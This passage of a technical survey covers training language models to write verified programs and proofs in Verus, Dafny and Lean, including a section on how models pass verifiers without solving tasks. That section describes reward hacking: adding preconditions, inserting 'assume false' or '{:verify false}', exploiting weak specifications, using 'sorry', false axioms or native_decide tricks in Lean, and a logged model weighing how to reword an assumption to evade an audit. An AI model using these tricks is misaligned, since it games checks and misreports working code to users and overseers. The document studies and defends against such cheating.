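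Sun and colleagues build the graph by using Verus to test subsets of the invariants in a verified reference proof. A subset is inductive if its invariants hold when the loop starts and each iteration preserves them without assuming any invariants outside the subset. An invariant depends on every other invariant that appears in all the inductive subsets containing it. If two invariants depend on each other, neither has to come first.

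A program with n invariants has 2ⁿ − 1 subsets to test, but the median program has only three invariants. Processing 531 programs took about 64 minutes, with a limit of 256 Verus calls for the few with more than eight invariants. The published pseudocode skips every set that contains an inductive subset already found. Taken literally, it would never add B4 to a set of bounds that had passed, so it couldn't find what B4 depends on. A reimplementation should follow the definition instead.

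The reward is

R = S × [G × (P + λ₁D) + λ₂F]

P is 1 if Verus accepts the program and 0 otherwise. S is 0 if the model changed the code or the specification, and 1 otherwise. F gives up to 0.4 for including the required sections, and G reduces the main reward if the counterexample or the plan is missing. Without G, the model could go back to ordinary reasoning. λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights. D gives the partial credit:

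D = (share of reference invariants present) × (share of dependencies in the right order)

The second factor covers only dependencies between invariants that are present. Suppose a model writes B1, B2, B4 and B3 in that order and omits B5. It has written four of the five invariants, so the first factor is 0.8. Those four have five dependencies among them: B2, B3 and B4 each depend on B1, and B4 also depends on B2 and B3. Only B4's dependency on B3 is out of order, because B3 comes after B4, so the second factor is also 0.8. D is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and moving B3 ahead of B4 would raise it to 0.8.

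TopoVerus checks for an invariant by comparing text, and counts it as present if the two versions share at least 60% of their distinct tokens. The faulty B5 differs from the correct one by a single symbol, so it would probably be accepted as a match. Hidden probes are more reliable here because they test what the invariants imply.

### What the ablations show

TopoVerus had little training data, only 461 repairs of 249 programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the counterexamples and plans for these repairs, given the reference proofs. Fine-tuning used these examples, and reinforcement learning then used the same programs. The test allowed up to ten rounds of repair for each of 471 problems. Both reinforcement learning versions in the table start from the model in the second row.

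| Version | All 471 | ObfsBench (266) | VeriCogen (89) | VeruSAGE (53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, ordinary reasoning | 39.3% | 42.9% | 38.2% | 15.1% |
| Fine-tuned, counterexample first | 50.5% | 55.3% | 48.3% | 9.4% |
| With pass-or-fail reward | 53.7% | 58.6% | 44.9% | 24.5% |
| With dependency reward | 61.6% | 69.9% | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Writing a counterexample first added 11.2 points before any reinforcement learning, although it hurt performance on the real systems code in VeruSAGE. The dependency reward added 7.9 points over the pass-or-fail reward, or about 37 problems.

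Roughly 30 of those 37 come from ObfsBench, which consists of disguised versions of VerusBench programs. If each of the seven test sets counts equally, the gain shrinks to 3.0 points, and with three tries per problem it almost disappears (61.5% against 61.4%). The training programs seem to include some from VerusBench. Sun and colleagues say these don't overlap with the test problems, but it isn't clear whether that rules out disguised versions. They also report no repeated training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

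The reward changed how the model writes. On 24 problems that both versions solved, the model trained with this reward put 95.8% of dependencies in the right order, compared with 43.8% for the pass-or-fail version. Both included nearly all the reference invariants, and Verus accepted all these proofs, so a proof doesn't need this order to pass. The order could still help the model while it writes, since each new invariant can build on the previous ones. But D also rewards the presence of reference invariants, and no version was trained on that part alone, so the improvement may come from ordinary partial credit instead of the order.

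Extra rounds of repair also narrow the gap. On a subset of 63 problems, the dependency version led by 55.6% to 49.2% after two rounds. After 32 rounds, it led by 69.8% to 68.3%, a difference of one problem.

Sun and colleagues also gave the counterexamples to other models, along with 118 failed proofs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash repaired 19.5% of the proofs, compared with 11.9% when it was given the first fine-tuned version's ordinary reasoning instead. Counterexamples from the pass-or-fail version helped it just as much, so the dependency reward made no difference in this case.

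### What each method needs

| Requirement | Obligation ratio | Dependency reward |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier output | Every failure, with its kind | Acceptance or rejection |
| Reference proofs | Only for hidden probes | For every training program |
| A stronger model | No | Yes, to write the fine-tuning examples |
| Suitable programs | Any with several obligations | Loops with invariants that depend on each other |

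Someone who has specifications but no proofs can use only the obligation ratio. It suits Dafny and Nagini, which report the kind of each failed obligation. Lean reports open goals instead, so its users would have to define their own categories and totals.

The dependency reward is an option for people who already have verified Verus programs, such as those from SAFE or VeruSyn. It ignores assertions and lemmas, so it is less useful for proofs that rely mainly on them. Testing every subset also becomes impractical for loops with many invariants. TopoVerus needs the reference proofs and the graph only during training, so the trained model can work on programs that nobody has verified.

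## How models pass the verifier without doing the task

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises the reward, and some ways of getting a program past the verifier are much easier than writing a correct one. A model can change the specification, use an escape hatch, or exploit a specification that requires too little or reveals the answer. An integrity audit can catch the first two but not the third, because a program that exploits a poor specification breaks no rule.

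### What the cheating looks like

Here is Find again, with a precondition that a model could add.

```
method Find(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (i: int)
  requires a.Length == 0                            // added
  // the original postconditions, Q1 to Q3, go here
{
  i := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts this program because the new precondition allows only empty arrays, and for an empty array 0 is the right answer.

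A model that leaves the specification alone can put an escape hatch in the body instead.

```
{
  i := 0;
  assume false;
}
```

The last line makes Dafny treat "false" as a fact. Anything follows from a false statement, so all three postconditions pass. For the array [4, 7] and x = 7, the method returns 0, although the 7 is at position 1. A less obvious version assumes only the postcondition that the model couldn't prove. The attribute "{:verify false}" makes Dafny skip verifying the method.

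The next program, shown with a few names changed, comes from Tan's reinforcement learning experiments in Dafny. The task, Cowbell Packing, is a packing problem, but its only postcondition is that the result must not be negative.

```
method PackCowbells(n: int, k: int, bells: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires ValidInput(n, k, bells)
  ensures result >= 0      // the only postcondition
{
  result := 0;
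}
```

An audit finds nothing here, because the specification is unchanged and the body contains only an ordinary assignment. Someone has to read the problem description to see that the program is wrong.

### Strict success and hack rate

Tan separates a raw pass, where Dafny accepts the program, from strict success:

strict success = raw pass, and specification unchanged, and no escape hatch

hack rate = share of raw passes that are not strict successes

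The specification here includes the method's signature, the types and any termination measures that came with the task. Suppose a model writes 200 answers, Dafny accepts 80, and 12 of those fail the audit. The strict success rate is 68 of 200, or 34%, and the hack rate is 12 of 80, or 15%. It helps to report both, because a model that can't yet prove anything may have a hack rate of 100% from only two or three accepted answers.

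Cowbell Packing counts "result := 0" as a strict success, so a hack rate of zero means only that the model didn't change the rules.

### A reward that rose from 0.022 to 0.581

Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, on 618 Dafny tasks derived from APPS, a collection of programming exercises, and held out another 265. For each task, the model received a description and a specification and wrote the code and proof in one turn, without feedback from Dafny.

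An answer had to compile and pass an audit to earn any reward. It then earned 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it didn't. The audit compared preconditions and postconditions with the originals, ignoring spaces and line breaks, and rejected answers containing "assume false" or "{:verify false}". Training used GRPO with some of DAPO's changes, eight answers per task and no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

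The average held-out reward was 0.022 before training and peaked at 0.581 after 430 steps. By step 500 it had fallen to 0.539, while the training reward had reached 0.752, which suggests overfitting. The run made about 200,000 calls to Dafny.

These averages include the credit for code that merely compiled, so they can be higher than the share of answers that verified. But that credit can't account for most of the rise. At the peak, where the average was 0.581, Dafny accepted between 53% and 58% of the answers. The lower figure assumes that all the other answers compiled, which makes the average v + 0.1(1 − v), where v is the share that verified. The upper figure assumes that none of the others compiled.

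To find out how the model did it, Tan read the answers to five held-out tasks, which the training program had logged at every checkpoint. The answers soon became short and then hardly changed from one checkpoint to the next. One was the "result := 0" above. Another, with shorter names here, came from a task about the area of a farm:

```
function FarmArea(w: int, h: int): int
  requires ValidFarm(w, h)
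{
  w * h - w - h + 1
}

method FindArea(w: int, h: int) returns (area: int)
  requires ValidFarm(w, h)
  ensures area == FarmArea(w, h) && area >= 0
{
  area := FarmArea(w, h);
}
```

Everything except the last assignment came with the task. The model had only to call the function that its postcondition mentioned.

The two answers do different kinds of harm. The cowbell program would give its users wrong results. The farm program returns the right area, but the model has learned to copy an answer instead of working one out. Marking the function as "ghost" would stop executable code from calling it, but the model could still copy the formula, because an exact specification for a task this simple is more or less the solution.

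Five tasks out of 265 can show how a model collects reward without solving problems, but not how often it does so. Some of the rise to 0.581 may well be real progress.

### Filtering the tasks

Tan then tried to remove the faulty tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each task from 0 to 3 on difficulty, on how faithfully the specification matched the description, and on how much the specification gave away (leakage). The filter kept tasks with a faithfulness of at least 2 and a difficulty of at least 1. It also capped leakage, probably at 1, but the printed rule lists faithfulness twice and omits leakage.

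The filtering this time started with all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the Vericoding Benchmark and kept 1,149. It kept 196 of the 677 APPS tasks, the lowest share of any source, and 294 of the 443 tasks from DafnyBench, whose programs people wrote by hand. Some tasks were rejected only because they were too easy, so these figures don't measure how many specifications were faulty.

The same kind of training worked much less well on the filtered tasks. Held-out reward started at 0.003, peaked at 0.247 after 120 steps and ended at 0.097 after 150. The training reward also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting doesn't explain the decline.

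Tan's abstract reports a final verified pass rate of 9.7%, but the table behind that figure gives the average reward, which includes credit for compiling. A model whose answers always compiled but never verified would score 0.1, so an average reward of 0.097 is possible without a single verified program. The model may have ended up writing mostly code that compiles but proves nothing. Logging the compile rate and the verified rate separately would have shown whether it did.

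The drop from 0.581 to 0.247 doesn't measure how much of the first result was cheating, because the second run also drew on different sources, left out easy tasks and required the model to answer in a structured format. Harder tasks also give GRPO fewer verified answers to learn from. If 0.3% of answers verify, only about 2% of groups of eight contain a verified one. Tan concludes that filtering made the reward more faithful but also sparser. Training on a dataset filtered this way will probably require a stronger starting model or graded credit for partial proofs.

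### An audit that overrules the verifier

In Tan's first run, a cheating answer scored 0, the same as one that didn't compile. Ma and colleagues penalize cheating more heavily and run two checks on every submission.

The specification check parses each clause of the specification in the submitted program and compares it with the original, so a model may reformat the file, reorder independent clauses or edit comments. The program fails if it adds a precondition, omits a postcondition, narrows a type or deletes a termination measure. Extra assertions inside a method body are allowed because they are part of the proof.

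The proof check searches what the model added for ways to bypass verification: unchecked assumptions, axioms and lemmas without proofs, and instructions to leave part of the program unverified. It ignores comments and text strings. It also ignores axioms that come with the task, which average 0.5 per task in SWE-Proof. If one of those axioms is false, a model can use it to prove anything, and the check won't detect this.

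The score of a submission is

s = Ω − A − 3P + 2V

Ω is the obligation ratio, the weighted share of the task's proof obligations that the program proves. A is 1 if the specification changed, P is 1 if the proof check failed, and V is 1 if the verifier accepts the program and both checks pass. (The printed formula makes the bonus depend only on the verifier and the proof check, but the ranges that Ma and colleagues give require an unchanged specification too.) The result is this order:

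| Attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, both checks passed | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Escape hatch | −2 or less |

Under this formula, Find with the added precondition scores at most 1 − 1 = 0, and Find with "assume false" scores at most 1 − 3 = −2. Cowbell Packing with "result := 0" scores 1 + 2 = 3, the highest possible score.

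The penalty for escape hatches is the largest because "assume false" works on every task. Without a large penalty, the reward would give a model that discovers this trick no incentive to learn anything else. In one logged attempt, the specification was impossible to satisfy. The model worked this out and filled the gap with an assumption, and the verifier reported every obligation as proved. The audit turned the bonus into a penalty. On its next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the check.

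A model could get past the proof check by rewording a forbidden construct, because the check relies on a list of such constructs. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the check is only as strong as that list. Anyone who moves to another language or a new release of the same verifier has to review the list again. The specification check does not have this weakness because it looks for exact, known content.

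The penalties are also weaker than the table suggests, because each attempt keeps the score of its best submission. A model that tries a cheat and then submits an honest partial proof loses nothing by trying. It can also run the audit on its own program before submitting. Cheating still became rare. Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions on DafnyBench failed the audit, depending on the model. For the 35-billion-parameter model, the rate fell to nearly zero, and on SWE-Proof code generation it ended at 0.4%. Many of the early failures may have been careless mistakes in copying a long specification. The later figures include only cheating that the audit can recognize.

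Another way to protect the specification is to never have the model write it out. In Tan's filtered run, the model returned only the code and helper definitions, and a script inserted them into the original file. This rules out copying errors, but the model's output still has to be searched for escape hatches. For a later run, Tan lowered the reward for cheating to −0.5, below the reward for any other kind of failure.

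### Lynette and other gates

For Verus, Sun and colleagues use Lynette, a checker from the earlier AutoVerus project. It parses the program before and after a repair and checks that only proof annotations differ. TopoVerus multiplies the rest of the reward by the result, S, which is 1 or 0. If the model changed the executable code or the specification, the reward is 0, even if Verus accepts the program. TopoVerus applies the same rule to its test results, under the name Safe-Pass.

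This kind of gate is simpler than a set of penalties, but it discourages cheating less. In TopoVerus, an honest failure can earn a small reward for including the required sections, so it scores only slightly above an answer that cheats. If every answer in a group cheats, they all score 0 and the group gives GRPO no training signal. A check on code and specifications also misses "assume" statements, because they are proof annotations, so it needs a separate search for statements that bypass the proof.

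These comparisons need an original specification to hold fixed, and there is none when the model's task is to write the specification, as in Re:Form. *SpecRL* (2026) describes a reward for this task that is 0 if the model changes the code, uses "assume", or writes an empty claim such as "ensures true" or "requires false". Without the rule against empty claims, an empty specification that verifies could score higher than a useful one that doesn't. The rule catches only the crudest cases and would still allow "ensures result >= 0".

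### Auditing Lean proofs

A Lean file can compile without proving what it appears to prove. A model can write "sorry" in place of a proof, which Lean accepts with a warning. It can also declare an axiom, such as the claim that false is true, and derive the theorem from that.

A less obvious way to pass the verifier is to use the tactic "native_decide", which compiles a test into machine code, runs it and accepts the answer as proof. This means trusting the compiler instead of the kernel. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that a submission can exploit this by using "implemented_by" to replace a function's compiled code with other code. Lean doesn't check that the two versions agree, so the machine code can return "true" where the definition gives "false".

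The `native_decide` tactic also has legitimate uses. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) first proves in Lean that whenever a checking program returns `true`, the formula it checked is sound. It then runs the program through `native_decide` because running it in the kernel would be slow. An audit should report every use of compiled evaluation, but whether to reject it depends on who wrote the code that runs.

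The basic tool is the command "#print axioms", which lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from lemmas. An ordinary proof uses at most three standard axioms, propext, Quot.sound and Classical.choice. "sorry" shows up as an extra axiom called sorryAx, and "native_decide" adds one of its own. Checking axioms is more reliable than searching the text for "sorry", since the gap may be in a lemma that the proof only cites. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports running the command on every proof that compiled and finding no hidden gaps in those from two small provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover.

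The command isn't enough against a model that is trying to cheat. A Lean file can run arbitrary code while it compiles, so it can interfere with the environment that produces the report. Lean has also had bugs. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), versions before 4.20.0 let the tactic "apply?" report success for a theorem that had never passed the kernel's normal check.

Independent checkers therefore start again from the compiled proof or the source. The first, lean4checker, replays everything through the kernel. *OEIS Open* (2026) explains that this shows the file is sound but not that it proves the right theorem. SafeVerify, which was developed from it, also requires the submission to keep the original statement and definitions, and allows only the three standard axioms. Comparator, from the organization that develops Lean, compiles the original and the submission in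 separate sandboxes, then compares the statements and replays the proof.

In the *OEIS Open* project, Comparator confirmed nearly everything SafeVerify had accepted. The exceptions were answers to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. Comparator also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because checking them ran out of time or memory.

Stricter checking takes longer. *AXLE* (2026) introduces a faster checker, verify_proof, which skips the replay, and compares it with the others on 1,000 real requests. The last column below shows how long each checker would take, at its measured speed, to check the 256 answers in one training step.

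| Checker | Requests per second | Time for 256 answers |
|---|---|---|
| verify_proof | 0.43 | 10 minutes |
| SafeVerify | 0.107 | 40 minutes |
| Comparator | 0.026 | 2.7 hours |

These speeds are for one 16-core machine that handled four requests at a time. verify_proof and SafeVerify agreed on 992 of the 999 requests where both returned a verdict. verify_proof did not wrongly accept any real request, but someone could construct one that it would. Requests from ordinary users are weak evidence about a model in training, because training reinforces any trick that raises the reward. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* therefore recommends using the strictest available checks in the reward. A sensible compromise is to run the fast checker on every answer and Comparator only on those that pass. If a fifth of the answers pass, Comparator's running time drops from 2.7 hours to about half an hour.

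### Proving that a task is broken

Some tasks, like the one with the impossible specification, can't be solved honestly, and it would be better to find them before a model works on them. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) does this for ordinary coding tasks, where a model builds from a written description and tests check the result. If the description and the tests contradict each other, the model can pass only by ignoring the description. In one example, the description required a login defense, but a corrupted test required its absence. The agent deleted the defense and reported that all tests passed.

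SpecGuard uses a language model in three roles. In the first, the model reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean function for the intended behavior. In the second, it translates the tests into Lean, and in the third, it connects the function to the translated tests. Lean then runs the function on the tested inputs. If a result differs from the one the test requires, Lean's kernel certifies that no program can match both the function and the test.

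Biyani and Dvijotham tested SpecGuard on SWE-bench tasks whose tests they had deliberately corrupted. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard certified a conflict in 51.1% of the tasks, wrongly labeled 8.1% sound, and gave no verdict on 34.9%. When the same model was used as a plain judge with five votes per task, it wrongly labeled 39.8% sound.

On the uncorrupted versions, however, SpecGuard raised a false alarm for 6.0% of tasks and the judge for 2.3%. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks are broken. At these rates, SpecGuard would flag about 29 broken tasks and 57 good ones, while the judge would flag about 30 broken tasks and 22 good ones. But SpecGuard's certificates show which input and which requirement conflict, so a person can check the claim instead of trusting a vote.

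That check is necessary because the kernel proves only that the two translations conflict. A mistranslated description leads to a valid proof about the wrong function. People examined 60 certificates and judged 52 faithful. SpecGuard found nine of 22 real conflicts from GitHub projects and certified eight of those nine.

SpecGuard would not have helped with Cowbell Packing, because it looks for tasks that no program can satisfy, and a correct program does satisfy "the result is not negative". Finding a weak specification requires searching for a wrong program that passes. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) does this for tests by asking a language model to write patches that pass them but behave differently from the correct fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. The same search could work on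 Dafny specifications before training, starting with bodies as simple as "result := 0". The model doing the search should be at least as capable as the one being trained, which may otherwise find gaps that the search missed.

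## Proof search and repair with a trained model

A model can still use the verifier after training. The verdicts no longer change the model's parameters, but they still separate correct answers from wrong ones, so a failed attempt uses up only time and tokens. The integrity audit must also stay in place, because a cheating answer is more likely to turn up among hundreds of candidates than in a single attempt.

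### Sampling many answers

The simplest way to use more computing time is to have the model write n answers to a task and keep one that passes. If each answer passes with probability p, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.05, ten answers give a 40% chance and 32 answers give 81%. Reaching 90% takes 45 answers.

This works for a single task when we know its p. It goes wrong when p is an average over many tasks, because a failure then suggests that the task is one of the hard ones, and the next attempt will probably fail as well. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, give figures that show how large the error can be. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model that writes Lean proofs up to 32 times on each of VERINA's 189 tasks. (Each run was itself a long search.)

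| Runs per task | Tasks solved | What the formula predicts from the one-run average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| 10 | 46.0% | 97% |
| 20 | 57.1% | 99.9% |
| 32 | 68.8% | over 99.9% |

The last column assumes that every task has the same 29.1% chance of being solved on each run, but the model probably solves some tasks on almost every run and others hardly ever. The extra runs were still worthwhile, since 32 runs solved more than twice as many tasks as one.

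Sampling more answers helps less when a model writes nearly the same answer each time, because it then solves each task either almost always or almost never. This would explain why the fine-tuned Dafny model of Bakšys and colleagues gained only 1.1 percentage points from ten attempts. A higher sampling temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often, gives more varied answers but also more mistakes.

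### Repairing from error messages

In a repair loop, such as the one in TopoVerus, the model revises its failed program using the verifier's error messages. If the program lacks only one invariant, the model can keep everything else. But each version depends on the one before it, and Tan warns that the model can use its whole budget on a proof plan it should have dropped.

Tan trained Qwen3-30B-A3B for such a loop in Dafny, using the 1,149 tasks left after filtering out weak and leaky specifications. The model has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token. It had up to four attempts at each task. After a failure, it received the original task, its latest program and Dafny's error messages, but no earlier attempts. Success earned a reward of 1 on the first attempt, 0.75 on the second, 0.56 on the third and 0.42 on the fourth.

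Before training, the model verified 5.4% of held-out tasks within four attempts. The best version verified 32.5%, and the last one 31.1%. (The 9.7% that Tan's abstract gives as the starting point comes from the earlier run with a 7-billion-parameter model, so it isn't a baseline for this one.)

Much of the improvement came from following the required output format, JSON. The share of the model's held-out answers that weren't valid JSON fell from about 70% to 1% or 2%. The share that compiled rose from about 5% to 67%, and the share that verified rose from 1% or 2% to about 10%.

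Of 320 validation episodes in Tan's logs, 90 ended with a verified program, and 87 of those succeeded on the first attempt. The first attempt therefore worked 27% of the time, while only 3 of the 233 episodes that began with a failure recovered, or about 1%. This difference can't be seen in the measured success rate of 31% over four attempts, which is close to the 34% expected if each attempt had an independent 10% chance.

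In the training logs, 558 episodes began with a failure, and in 293 of them (52.5%) the model later returned an empty or nearly empty edit. On one task, its first answer had a reasonable loop with an invariant that Dafny couldn't prove on entry. Its second answer had an empty body, and the last two contained no code, so the program didn't compile.

One of the few successful repairs was for a method that finds the largest element of an array. The model's first invariants were too weak to prove the postcondition. On the fourth attempt, it split the postcondition into two claims and used both as invariants: the current maximum is among the elements checked so far, and none of those elements is larger.

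The reward may explain part of the problem. An empty body that compiled but didn't verify earned 0.1, the same as a serious attempt that lacked one invariant. Only 14 of the 558 episodes recovered, so training also had few good repairs to reinforce.

Repair can work better than it did for Tan. In Ma and colleagues' annotation repair run, which allowed more turns and gave credit for partial proofs, nearly half of the attempts that failed at first later recovered. Anyone who builds a repair loop should log which attempt succeeds and compare the loop with the same number of fresh attempts. Tan didn't make this comparison, so we can't tell whether four fresh attempts would have done better than one attempt with three repairs.

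### A second model that only writes annotations

A program can also fail because the model that wrote its code is bad at proofs. Ma and colleagues therefore train a separate model, which they call a proof specialist, on annotation repair alone and then freeze its parameters. A second model learns to write code and proofs with the specialist's help.

Each time the coding model submits a program, the specialist replaces the program's annotations with its own and leaves the code unchanged. The environment scores both versions and counts the better one, so a bad suggestion can't lower the score. It also returns the specialist's version to the coding model, which can use it in the next submission. For example, if the coding model writes a correct loop for Find but leaves out I2, the specialist only has to supply that invariant.

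On DafnyBench code generation, the specialist raised the 35-billion-parameter model's result from 88.7% to 93.5%, a gain of six tasks out of 124. On SWE-Proof, the result rose from 87.5% to 100%. At 1.7 billion parameters, the specialist brought no visible gain. It can't correct wrong code, so it is most useful when the coding model usually writes the right program but can't finish the proof. Using it requires running a second model and checking every submission twice.

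### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

Long proofs are hard to write in one piece, even with error messages. In Lean, a model can instead state several lemmas, show that the theorem follows from them, and prove each one separately. One of Tan's tasks was to prove the correctness of a function that joins two arrays, a and b. Three lemmas are enough:

- the length of the result is the length of a plus the length of b
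- the first part of the result matches a
- the remaining part matches b

Direct attempts with repair failed on this task, while a search that split the theorem succeeded.

Tan's search builds on an earlier system, Hilbert. The model first tries to prove the whole theorem. If that fails, it writes a sketch, a proof that uses intermediate claims without proving them. Each claim becomes a separate theorem, and the model can prove it, repair a failed proof or split it again. Lean then checks the reassembled proof, since proofs that pass separately may fail when combined. In some versions, another model call, the "proof reviser", decides whether to repair a branch, split it further or abandon it.

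The search ran on GPT-5.3 Codex, a large commercial model, so its results are evidence about the method and not about small models. Tan compared several versions on 26 Lean tasks that a simple baseline had failed to solve.

| Method | Solved, out of 26 | Model calls | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct proof with repair | 12 | 159 | $18.85 |
| Direct proof with repair and Lean tools | 6 | 56 | Not recorded |
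| Shallow splitting, little repair | 7 | 4,204 | $57.59 |
| Shallow splitting with repair | 14 | 4,945 | $97.58 |
| Recursive splitting, little repair | 11 | 5,962 | $101.65 |
| Recursive splitting with repair and tools for each lemma | 17 | 3,194 | $43.51 |
| Recursive splitting with the proof reviser | 18 | 3,231 | $132.69 |

The two versions that used splitting with little repair solved fewer tasks than direct proof with repair, despite using at least 26 times as many model calls. Access to tools for searching Lean's library and inspecting open goals didn't help on its own either. Tan suggests that the tools gave the model more ways to search unproductively.

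With only 26 tasks, the difference between solving 17 and 18 means little. But compared with direct proof and repair, the 17-task version cost about $5 for each additional task it solved, while the 18-task version cost about $19. Direct proof might also have solved more tasks with a similar budget, but Tan didn't test this.

The advantage shrank on harder problems. On 42 VERINA tasks that simpler methods had failed, recursive search with tools and the reviser solved 7, at about $43 each. Tan also built Dalek-Bench from a Rust cryptography library that Aeneas had translated into Lean. On 30 of its tasks, direct proof with tools solved 5, direct proof solved 3, and recursive search solved 2 in a run that Tan describes as incomplete. Proofs in this library depend on its existing lemmas and conventions, which a model has to find before it can choose a useful split.

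### How Goedel-Code-Prover scores a split

A search needs some way to recognize a good split before it spends time proving the lemmas. Li and colleagues compute a score for this, which they use both as a training reward and to rank splits during the search. For a theorem G and lemmas L₁ to Lₖ, the score is

S = v × r

The first factor, v, is 1 if the split passes two checks and 0 otherwise. First, Lean must confirm that the theorem follows from the lemmas. Second, a tool called quickcheck tests each lemma on up to 1,000 random inputs and must not find a counterexample. Without the second check, the model could propose a false lemma, such as a claim that some list is empty and has a positive length. The theorem would follow immediately, but nobody could prove the lemma. Quickcheck can miss a rare counterexample, which wastes time but can't produce a false proof, because Lean still requires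 a proof of every lemma.

The second factor, r, measures how much simpler the lemmas are than the theorem. Let d be the number of operators in a statement, counting logical ones such as "and" or "for all" and program operations such as addition. Then

d̄ = T log Σ exp(d(Lᵢ) / T)

r = max(1 − d̄ / d(G), 0)

When T is small, d̄ is close to the size of the largest lemma. The model therefore gains little by splitting off a trivial fact and leaving the rest of the theorem in one lemma.

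In an example from *Goedel-Code-Prover*, a function returns the one number that appears only once in a list where every other number appears twice. The theorem has 18 operators. The lemma that filtering the list for the unique number leaves a single element has 7 operators, and the lemma that every other number appears exactly twice has 8. If T is 1, d̄ is about 8.3 and r is about 0.54. A lemma that repeated the theorem would have 18 operators and reduce r to 0.

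Counting operators is a crude measure, since a short statement can be very hard to prove. Li and colleagues tested this measure on 32 theorems that people had already split into lemmas. It gave a positive score to 9 of the 14 theorems about program correctness and to none of the other 18. They say the score is meant for program correctness, where a postcondition often expands into many operations, but even there it would have rejected five splits that people had found useful.

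On VERINA, the difficulty remaining after splitting predicted quite well which tasks the model would solve. In about 90% of pairs with one solved and one unsolved task, the solved task had the lower remaining difficulty. But this test used the difficulty values before normalization, so the result may be partly because smaller theorems are easier.

### Training the 8-billion-parameter prover

Li and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to translate about 5,000 programming problems into Lean. They then used GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash to produce 281,000 examples of splitting theorems and 151,000 examples of completing proofs. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on both sets, so a single model does both jobs.

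Li and colleagues then ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning on 16 GPUs. The model learned to split theorems through GRPO, with S as the reward. It learned to complete proofs by continuing to imitate successful ones, including its own. When it failed to complete a proof, a larger model supplied one. Li and colleagues kept the two methods separate because proof completion gives only a pass-or-fail signal, and the graded reward for splitting would otherwise dominate training. They added new lemmas from successful splits to the training problems.

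When the trained model receives a theorem, it repeatedly splits the open statement with the most operators. It stops splitting after 128 rounds, or earlier if another split would leave more than 32 lemmas open. It then tries to prove the lemmas, using Lean's error messages to repair its proofs for up to 128 rounds.

With 32 runs per task, the model proved 68.8% of the theorems in VERINA, 54.0% in CLEVER (another Lean collection) and 62.3% in the Lean part of AlgoVeri. Overall, it proved 62.0% of the 427 theorems. Quickcheck found counterexamples to 47 of the others, so they can't be proved. The model proved about 70% of the theorems not known to be false. All the tasks came with finished code, so they are easier to compare with annotation repair than with verified code generation.

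The best of the other provers that Li and colleagues tested, BFS-Prover-V2 with 32 billion parameters, proved 23.8% of the theorems with 128 attempts at each. Each of the smaller model's 32 runs could include many rounds of splitting and repair, so the comparison doesn't show that the smaller model is better at writing proofs.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the search and the fine-tuning examples. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model without special training, went from 20.1% to 44.9% on VERINA when it used the same search. Reinforcement learning added much less to the 8-billion-parameter model, raising its VERINA result at 32 runs from 66.1% to 68.8%, or five tasks. Li and colleagues trained only once, so this gain could be chance. Someone with a limited budget should probably build the search and collect fine-tuning examples first.

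Lean still rejected 45% to 59% of the proposed splits after training, depending on the test set, because the lemmas didn't prove the theorem.

### Leanstral

Someone who needs a Lean prover can also download one. Mistral AI's *Leanstral* (March 2026) presents an open model with about 120 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active per token. *Leanstral 1.5* followed in July 2026 and gives the size as 119 billion, again with 6 billion active. The low active count reduces the computation per token, but all 119 billion parameters still have to fit in memory, which takes about 119 gigabytes at one byte each.

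Mistral says little about how it trained the first version, only that it prepared the model to work in real Lean projects and with a particular set of Lean tools. For version 1.5, it describes three stages: additional general training (“mid-training”), supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with CISPO, an algorithm related to GRPO. The reinforcement learning used two environments. In one, the model had to prove or disprove a theorem, and it revised its proof after each error from Lean. In the other, it worked in a project directory, where it could edit files, run commands and inspect open goals. A modified version of SafeVerify checked the final proofs. Mistral doesn't say how much data or computing time any of this took.

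Mistral reported the scores and costs below from FLTEval, a test it built from changes to a project formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It does not say how many attempts the Claude models made.

| Model | Attempts | Score | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leanstral | 1 | 21.9 | $18 |
| Leanstral | 2 | 26.3 | $36 |
| Leanstral | 16 | 31.9 | $290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not stated | 23.7 | $549 |
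| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not stated | 39.6 | $1,650 |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 1 | 28.9 | Not stated |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 8 | 43.2 | About a seventh of Opus 4.6 |

The first version was much cheaper than Opus 4.6 but never reached its score, even with 16 attempts. Version 1.5 exceeded that score with eight. Making several attempts is a fair way to use a cheap model for proofs, because Lean can identify one that works. But according to Mistral AI, FLTEval also requires new mathematical definitions, and Lean can't check whether a definition is the intended one. A user would have to review those attempts, and the table leaves out the cost of that review.

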